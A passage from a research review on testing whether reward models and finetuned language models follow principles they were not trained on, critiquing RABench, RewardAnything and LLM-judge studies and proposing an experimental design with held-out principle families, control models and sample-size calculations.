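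Ten language models wrote the candidate responses, each with an instruction to follow the principle. Four larger models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then judged the responses, scoring each from 1 to 5 and ranking them. An algorithm looked for the longest sequence of responses in one judge's ranking whose order enough judges supported, for example three of the four. According to the published pseudocode, it put the remaining responses at the bottom and took all the scores from that judge. A response the judges disagreed about could therefore end up last.

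Two people checked every ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept the 1,002 that both accepted. The checkers agreed with each other in 89 per cent of cases. This check removes many bad labels, but it also removes the cases in which language models and people apply a principle differently, which would show how far to trust a judge. People are also more likely to accept a plausible ranking than to produce the same one themselves.

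The reward model is Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 rankings, which Yu and colleagues made in the same way but without the human check. It writes out its reasoning, then scores all the responses together. Training penalises a mistake more heavily when the true scores of the two responses are far apart. The table gives the share of pairs that each model ordered correctly (chance is 50 per cent) and Kendall's τ, a rank correlation.

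| Model | Pairs in the right order | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B (fixed preferences) | 63.0% | 0.26 |
| GRM 3B (fixed preferences) | 64.8% | 0.30 |
| FsfairX 8B (fixed preferences) | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.3% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 0.61 |
| RewardAnything 8B | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 0.65 |

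RewardAnything, a small trained model, does about as well as GPT-4.1 on unseen principles. But GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped set the correct answers, and RewardAnything was trained on rankings from the same source. Its score of 81.9 per cent measures agreement with the consensus of a few language models, filtered by people.

Some of the improvement over Qwen3-8B may also be unrelated to principles. For complete rankings without ties, τ equals twice the accuracy minus one. Most rows of the table fit this closely, but those for untrained Qwen and Gemini do not. Their τ values correspond to accuracies of about 76 and 80 per cent. The likeliest explanation is that unusable outputs were counted as errors in the accuracy figures but left out of the correlations. If so, about half of RewardAnything's 10.6-point gain comes from producing a valid ranking more reliably.

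A more serious problem is that much of RABench can be solved without knowing the principle. FsfairX has fixed preferences and still gets 71.4 per cent. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, their model, RewardAnything, still reached 67.4 per cent. More than half of its lead over chance therefore does not depend on the principle, probably because stronger models wrote responses that were better in general as well as closer to the principle. The remaining 14.5 points are the better estimate of what RewardAnything gains from the principle in its prompt.

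The training method also mattered here. Reinforcement learning gave 81.9 per cent, while supervised finetuning on the same data gave 62.3 per cent, which is worse than no training. This agrees with Chu and colleagues' results on changed rules in card games and navigation.

### Which principles were hard to apply

RABench's published scores cover the five categories of principle but not single principles, and they differ little between categories. RewardAnything did best on content (84.2 per cent) and worst on structure (81.1). GPT-4.1 also did best on content (86.0) but did worst on tone (81.6). With 50 principles spread over five categories, gaps this small could easily come from the choice of principles.

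The wording of a principle made more difference. Yu and colleagues varied it on the hard part of RM-Bench, an older benchmark that pairs short, correct answers with long, wrong ones. RewardAnything scored 82.5 per cent when told to consider only correctness and 81.6 per cent when told to use length as a tie-breaker, but did notably worse when told to weigh the two equally. Naming two goals without ranking them could even produce a lower score than the vague principle "Good responses are preferred." But the benchmark's answer key always favours correctness, so a reward model that faithfully gave length equal weight should disagree with it. The low score therefore does not show that RewardAnything misapplied the principle.

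In a published example of a harder kind of conflict, the principle asks for gentle teasing and the user asks how to steal a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave a humourless refusal 1 out of 5 and a playful response that listed tools for the theft 2 out of 5, but it ranked the refusal higher.

To test whether the reward model could also be used to train a language model, Yu and colleagues wrote a new principle outside the 200. It required refusing harmful requests, answering safe ones, and offering gentle alternatives in place of blunt refusals. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. The trained model refused slightly fewer safe requests and offered alternatives more often when it refused. GPT-4.1 also preferred its writing to that of a copy trained with Skywork's reward model. The test used only one principle, and it concerned safety, on which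 language models have already had plenty of training. Still, the result suggests a way round the problem of transfer, because only the reward model had to apply a principle it had not been trained on, while the language model could learn that principle through ordinary training.

### Principles that a reward model writes for itself

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) tests whether a reward model does better with principles written for the question at hand. The researchers had GPT-4o write principles for each test item and score the responses with them, four times per item. They then kept the principles that led to the correct verdict. The table shows accuracy on two sets of response pairs, one for difficult chat requests and one for IFEval instructions.

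| Judge and principles | Difficult chat | IFEval pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, its own | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B, none | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B, its own | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B, filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-generated principles barely help, while filtered ones help significantly. The first claim does not fit Gemma's 5-point gain on chat. The second may overstate the benefit, because the filter used the correct answers to the test items. A principle can pass such a filter by luck, or because it happens to describe the winning response. Even with this advantage, GPT-4o gained less than 2 points on either set.

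The results were more convincing after Liu and colleagues finetuned Gemma to write principles and then apply them, rewarding it when its scores picked out the best response. When given this model's unfiltered principles, GPT-4o scored 78.1 and 58.3 per cent, slightly above its results with the filtered ones. This suggests that training can improve a model's ability to write useful criteria. Applying a principle set by a user is a different skill, because a model that writes its own criteria can choose ones it can already apply.

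### Judges and people on unfamiliar criteria

Research on language-model judges mostly uses criteria that the models know well. A review in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from such studies that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another, even in subjective domains. In one of the studies, GPT-4 matched the human consensus on chatbot answers more often than individual raters did. This agreement may not extend to new principles. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) notes that most evaluation schemes match what a model would have learned in training, so a judge can score well without following its instructions. It cites an earlier finding that the best judges did better with no instructions or scoring criteria.

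How precisely a criterion is defined seems to matter more than how common it is. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges applied three criteria made for that benchmark, including whether a proposed law was valid. Their agreement with the combined labels of five experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of the experts' agreement with each other. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that verdicts were most stable on observable features, such as whether a response is a refusal.

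*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five language-model judges with the same three people on the same items. Agreement between judges and people was 88 per cent of the level among the people on a verifiable criterion, but only 58 and 66 per cent on two subjective ones. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human-rights cases, found a similar difference. Three judges matched human labels for whether a step of legal reasoning was present 96 to 98 per cent of the time, but on graded qualities the best of them, GPT-5.5, correlated at only 0.33 with the human ranking. The judges also agreed with one another far more than the annotators did. Agreement among several language models, on which RABench's rankings depend, is therefore weak evidence that people would agree too.

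A judge can also rank models correctly but exaggerate the gaps between them. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores correlated strongly with human ones but were too high for the best models and too low for the worst. In Reflect-Reasoning's human check, the judge also gave the trained model a larger lead than people did. If a judge exaggerated every gain by the same factor, the error would cancel out of a gain ratio but would still inflate every win rate.

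None of these studies looks at summaries written under unusual principles. The closest evidence on summaries is still the 2024 work by Hu and colleagues, in which judges confused even familiar criteria such as fluency and relevance. The words "philosophical" and "sarcastic" are well known but loosely defined, so the results on subjective criteria are probably the better guide to how far GPT-4 could be trusted with them.

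### Judging compared with writing

Judging is probably easier than writing, because a judge only has to notice a difference in text that already exists, and a partial grasp of the principle may be enough for that. Bell and colleagues found that instruction-finetuned models notice a broken principle more reliably than they write a conforming response on the first attempt. RewardAnything reports that training on 150 principles was enough for an 8-billion-parameter judge to match GPT-4.1 on 50 others, at least on RABench. But none of these studies had one model both judge and write under the same unseen principles, with people scoring both.

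For constraints that involve counting or exact form, judging may well be harder than writing. GPT-4o picked the right response in only 56 per cent of the IFEval pairs, hardly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while many leading models of 2025 satisfied more than 80 per cent of IFEval's constraints when writing. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a writer seldom meets a constraint by accident. Still, a writer can often satisfy a word limit by being brief, whereas a judge has to count. Judging is therefore probably easier than writing for principles of style, tone and content, but there is no good reason to assume the same for principles in general.

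## How to design a test on unseen principles

SAMI's held-out result has at least three possible explanations. Llama 3 may have learned to follow principles in general, to write better summaries whatever the principle, or to apply a few learned styles to new principles that resemble the trained ones. A second experiment could distinguish between these using the same task and the same kind of judge. It would need many more principles but only a few times as many comparisons.

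### Drawing the principles from a stated population

The researchers first have to say which principles their claim is about. They could limit it to instructions about style, tone or depth that people would give for a summary of a personal post, since "any principle at all" is too vague to sample from. They could then ask several hundred people to write three such instructions each, remove exact duplicates, and draw at random from the remaining list. Bell and colleagues did something similar for general values, combining statements from PRISM, a dataset of what people want from AI, with others that an earlier project had collected. A language model could write the list instead, but the claim would then cover only what that model writes in response to the prompt used.

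Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in any evaluation as a random draw from a larger, unseen population, because the skill behind the answers matters more than the particular questions. This assumption is convenient but false for most benchmarks. Researchers can make it true by writing down the population and drawing from it at random.

Researchers should draw three sets of principles: one for training, one for testing, and one for making choices such as the number of training steps or the wording of the prompt. Bell and colleagues set aside 16 principles for such choices, in addition to their 16 test principles. Without this third set, researchers may be tempted to use the test principles to choose a version of the model. For example, SAMI's training produces a model at each of three iterations, and picking whichever did best on the held-out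 principles would inflate the win rate on those principles.

Each test constitution should contain a single principle. SAMI's constitutions contained two, so we can't tell how well the model followed "philosophical" on its own. Pairs of principles are also worth testing, but in a separate experiment.

### What Baxter's theory assumes

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) explains why the draw has to be random. It asks when experience with many tasks should help with new ones. In its model, tasks are drawn at random from a probability distribution over related tasks, called the environment, and the learner receives the same number of examples of each. The learner uses these examples to choose a hypothesis space, the set of solutions it will consider for later tasks. In one experiment that Baxter describes, a system learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters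 and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

The main theorem gives a condition under which success on the training tasks carries over. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the average error on new tasks is at most ε higher than on the training tasks if each task has enough examples and

n ≥ (256/ε²) · log(8C/δ)

Here C measures how many different hypothesis spaces the learner can choose from, and errors range from 0 to 1. In a test of principles, a task would be one principle and an example would be one post.

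The bound is useless for deciding how many principles to train on. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, it gives about 130,000 tasks even when C has its smallest possible value, 1. That many tasks would be enough in the worst case, so the bound doesn't show that SAMI's fifteen principles were too few. The setting also differs in an important way, because Baxter's learner gets examples of each new task before it has to perform, while a language model gets only a sentence such as "summaries should be as philosophical as possible".

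The theorem's number is less useful than its assumption that the training tasks are drawn independently from Q and the new tasks come from the same Q. Fränken and colleagues' principles do not meet this condition. Claude Opus wrote and then revised them as a list, so "sarcastic" was probably not independent of "satirical". The researchers then held out the end of the list. The fifteen learned principles and the five held-out ones were therefore not drawn from a common distribution, let alone one that includes the principles a hospital might write. Splitting the list at random would have partly fixed this by making the held-out principles comparable with the learned ones.

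Even under ideal sampling, the theorem is about average error across tasks. Baxter points out that performance could still be very bad on some tasks, though the theorem limits how common such tasks can be. If the average error is 0.1, up to a fifth of the tasks could have an error of 0.5 or more. A model could therefore do well on average on unseen principles but fail on a substantial minority of them.

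### Splitting by family and rotating

A random split puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, as happened with Bell and colleagues' principles about truthfulness. Researchers should therefore sort the principles into families before splitting them. "Humorous", "satirical" and "sarcastic" would form one family, and "concise" and "minimalist" another. Two people could do the sorting independently, but comparing the summaries is better. If a judge cannot tell summaries written under "satirical" from those written under "sarcastic", the two principles belong in the same family, even if their definitions differ.

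The researchers then assign each family as a whole to either training or testing. When the "humorous" family is held out, the model trains on none of its three members, and all of them count as far principles. To get near principles as well, the researchers hold out one member of some training families, for example "minimalist" while the model trains on "concise". They report the two groups separately. A much smaller gain for the far group would suggest that training had only strengthened separate links for the learned styles.

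The result from a single split may be due to luck, so it is better to divide the families into five groups and train five models, each with a different group held out. SAMI's Llama experiment took 24 gradient steps over its three iterations, so five such runs would take 120 steps, which is few for finetuning.

A second and perhaps greater advantage of rotation is that each principle is held out in one run and available for training in the others, so researchers can compare results for "philosophical" when it is held out and when it is learned. SAMI compared five principles with fifteen different ones, so if the five happened to be easier, that would have hidden a loss in transfer.

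### Three models to compare with

The base model is the natural first baseline, since the question is what training adds. But a trained model can easily beat it for reasons unrelated to following the principles. Comparing the trained model with an instruction-finetuned version of the same base model is more practical, because it shows whether the new training offers anything that ordinary finetuning does not. For SAMI, that version would be Llama 3 70B Instruct.

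The third model is a control, finetuned for as long as the SAMI model but on summaries without any principles. Its training data can be the summaries that SAMI produced, in styles such as pirate speak or emojis, with the constitutions removed from the prompts. The control is then trained to write complete summaries in many styles but cannot learn to connect each style with the principle behind it. If the control beats the base model in 62 per cent of comparisons and the SAMI model does so in 67 per cent, most of SAMI's lead over the base model does not come from training on principles.

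A gain of this kind is likely, because Hewitt and colleagues found a very large one when they trained Llama 2 on responses alone. They repeated the experiment with OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally put instruction data into its pretraining. Training on responses alone raised its win rate against an instruction-finetuned version from 4.7 to 43.7 per cent. Responses that begin by restating the instruction could still teach the model to connect the two, but slightly under 10 per cent of the responses did so, and removing the restatements left the win rate at 43.3 per cent. SAMI's models sometimes repeat the wording of their constitution, so this wording also needs to be removed from the summaries used for the control.

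The control is imperfect because it differs from SAMI in more than the presence of principles: it learns by imitating text, while SAMI learns from contrasts. The test must also give all the models the same prompt and have either all or none of them reason before summarising.

### The swapped-principle control

The gains of early instruction tuning led people to believe that models had learned to follow instructions, and *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* tested that belief by altering the instructions. A similar test works for principles. For each post, the trained model and the base model each write one summary under "sarcastic" and one under its antithesis, "genuine and sincere". As usual, the judge picks the more sarcastic of the two "sarcastic" summaries and the more sincere of the two "sincere" ones. Then the judge applies the wrong principle to the "sincere" pair, picking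 the more sarcastic summary.

The table gives invented win rates for the trained model under three explanations.

| What training did | "Sarcastic" summaries judged for sarcasm | "Sincere" summaries judged for sincerity | "Sincere" summaries judged for sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught conditional following | 67% | 65% | 36% |
| Improved summaries in general | 67% | 65% | 64% |
| Taught a sarcastic trait | 67% | 34% | 68% |

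A test that uses only "sarcastic" gives the results in the first column, where the three explanations look the same. Adding the antithesis, as SAMI's third experiment apparently did, gives the results in the second column and reveals the trait. It doesn't detect general improvement, because a judge that prefers the more readable summary will prefer it whatever the question. Detecting that requires swapping the question, so that the judge looks for sarcasm in summaries that were supposed to be sincere. A model that follows its prompt should lose this comparison.

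The difference between the first and last columns, here called the swap gap, summarises this. It is 31 points for conditional following, 3 for general improvement and −1 for the trait. The researchers would calculate it for every test principle and report the average.

In practice the numbers will be less clear. Two sincere summaries may contain no sarcasm, and a judge forced to choose between them will guess. The last column would then be near 50 per cent even for a model that follows principles perfectly, and the gap would shrink to about 17 points. Letting the judge declare a tie reveals these cases. The method also needs an antithesis that a sensible writer could want. "Disorganised and difficult to follow" is a poor choice, because a model that refuses to write badly would appear to ignore its prompt.

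Even with the swap, a summary that only repeats its principle's wording gets credit, because it also changes with the prompt. Deleting the principle's words from every summary before judging removes most of this advantage.

Hewitt and colleagues' test, which compared the probabilities of matching and mismatched responses, resembles the swap. But it scores existing texts, so a base model can pass it and still seldom write an acceptable response. The swap scores what the models write, and could detect a model like the one Bell and colleagues trained, which answered the stereotype questions almost identically under opposite constitutions.

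### How many principles and how many posts

Suppose the researchers can collect 1,000 comparisons, expect a win rate near 65 per cent, and believe that true win rates vary between principles with a standard deviation of 10 points. They can use the standard-error formula given earlier to decide how to divide the comparisons. The last column accounts for their having to estimate the spread from the same principles.

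| Principles | Posts for each | Standard error | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 4.7 points | 52 to 78% |
| 20 | 50 | 2.7 points | 59 to 71% |
| 50 | 20 | 2.1 points | 61 to 69% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8 points | 61 to 69% |

Testing fifty principles instead of five cuts the standard error by more than half with the same total number of comparisons. Testing a hundred reduces it only slightly further.

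The same point can be expressed with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from survey statistics. It equals 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of comparisons per principle and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between principles, about 0.044 in this example. With 200 posts for each of five principles, the design effect is 9.7, so the 1,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 103 independent ones. With 20 posts for each of fifty principles, they are equivalent to about 545. *GYROval* also cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for standard errors that correct for clustering, because with fewer the correction tends to be too small. When whole families are held out, the cluster is arguably the family, so fifty principles from ten families would provide only ten clusters, well below that minimum.

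Comparisons between groups need more data. With fifty near and fifty far principles and 20 posts for each, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of 2.9 points, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 8 points. Comparing learned with held-out principles needs less data because the rotation puts each principle in both roles. If being held out lowers every principle's win rate by about the same amount, the standard error for fifty principles is 2.1 points. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever two sets of scores share the same questions. At a correlation of 0.5, they halve the variance (Miller's worked example gives a third, but the formula beside it gives a half).

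Miller also warns against making scores less noisy by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. In one example with true-or-false questions, always taking the most probable answer triples the smallest variance that repeated sampling could reach, and in another it shifts the average score. SAMI's models always chose the most probable token. A test of how a model behaves for users should sample at the temperature they will get, with several summaries per post if the scores are too noisy.

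Training also adds variation. Hewitt and colleagues averaged five training runs for each setting, and their win rates typically varied by about a point between runs. The five rotated models partly capture this variation, but they also differ in their training principles.

### What to report besides the average

The researchers should publish the win rate and the swap gap for every principle. With 20 posts, a single principle's win rate has a standard error of almost 11 points, so the list is more useful for spotting patterns than for judging individual principles. Among fifty principles with no true effect, two or three would look significant by chance. *evalci* corrects for this by adjusting the significance tests for every comparison made, reported or not. The researchers could then retest the ten worst principles on 200 posts each, using new posts because some of the ten will have done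 badly only by chance.

A test should report response lengths for each pair. Bell and colleagues started with pairs in which the trained model's response was shorter, then raised the maximum length ratio in steps of 0.1 up to 3 and plotted the win rate at each step. If the win rate rises steeply as the ratio increases, that suggests the judge is rewarding length. For "concise" or "minimalist", length is part of the principle, so the curve means little.

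Faithfulness to the post needs its own score, because a model can become more sarcastic by inventing something to mock. For each post, the researchers could list five or six facts, such as the 28 pounds and the four months in the weight-loss post, and count how many each summary contradicts. A person should check the doubtful cases, because an automatic checker may well take sarcasm literally and wrongly count a line such as "What a triumph, half a pound regained" as a contradiction.

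Finally, people should judge part of the sample under every principle, not only the easy ones. If human agreement is much lower on held-out principles than on learned ones, the judge's errors alone could lower the gain ratio. In Bell and colleagues' study, individual annotators agreed with the majority of the others in 52 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the test, and the judge agreed with the human majority in 73 to 79 per cent. They chose a Claude model as the judge because GPT models had supplied the reward in training, a precaution worth copying. They also note that their annotators were all in the United States, which matters for sarcasm because people in different countries may disagree about whether a sentence is sarcastic.

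### Kripke's objection

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that even if the trained model passed all of this, it would still be unclear which rule it had learned. They use Kripke's example of a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 and, asked for 68 plus 57, answers 125. The person's earlier answers also fit another operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so those answers don't show whether "plus" meant addition or quus. A summarisation model could likewise have learned "be sarcastic, unless the post is longer than any in the test", and no finite test excludes every rule of this kind.

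A trained model has a disposition to respond in certain ways to any prompt, including new ones, because it assigns probabilities to responses. Barman and colleagues argue that this doesn't settle which rule the model follows, because a disposition to add and a disposition to "quadd" would have produced the same answers so far. Kripke's answer was that a community keeps its members to a rule by correcting them. Barman and colleagues accept this for speakers but not for models under test, which are only compared with a benchmark, a fixed set of past judgements about fixed cases. Researchers could come closer to an ongoing practice of correction by drawing new principles from new people every year, which would also prevent developers from training on the test in advance.

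Barman and colleagues propose testing whether a model can form a rule separately from whether it can apply one. On 214 school mathematics problems, a model first had to write the solution as a formula and then apply that formula to a variant with different numbers. The 32-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models solved 91.6 and 90.2 per cent of the variants directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 per cent using their own formulas. In another test, the larger model had to add five-digit numbers by a stated procedure. It got 90 of 100 sums right but followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. These tests require a correct answer that someone can specify in advance, and a principle such as "philosophical" has none. The nearest equivalent for summaries would be to have the model first write down what the principle requires for a given post, and then check the summary against that.

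The objection is strongest against the claim that a model has grasped a principle for all possible cases, and much weaker against a claim about a list of principles that the researchers have written down. If they draw fifty principles at random from a list of a thousand and the model follows most of them, ordinary statistics supports an estimate for the other 950. Barman and colleagues themselves distinguish Kripke's argument from general doubt about induction. The test can also eliminate rival explanations if the researchers name them and include cases in which they predict different summaries. Very long posts would show whether the model follows the rule about length, and the far principles would show whether it only stretches learned styles. A developer whose users write instructions like those on the list can rely on such an estimate without knowing which rule the model has learned. For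 a hospital's reporting rules, which are not on the list, the developer would need another sample.
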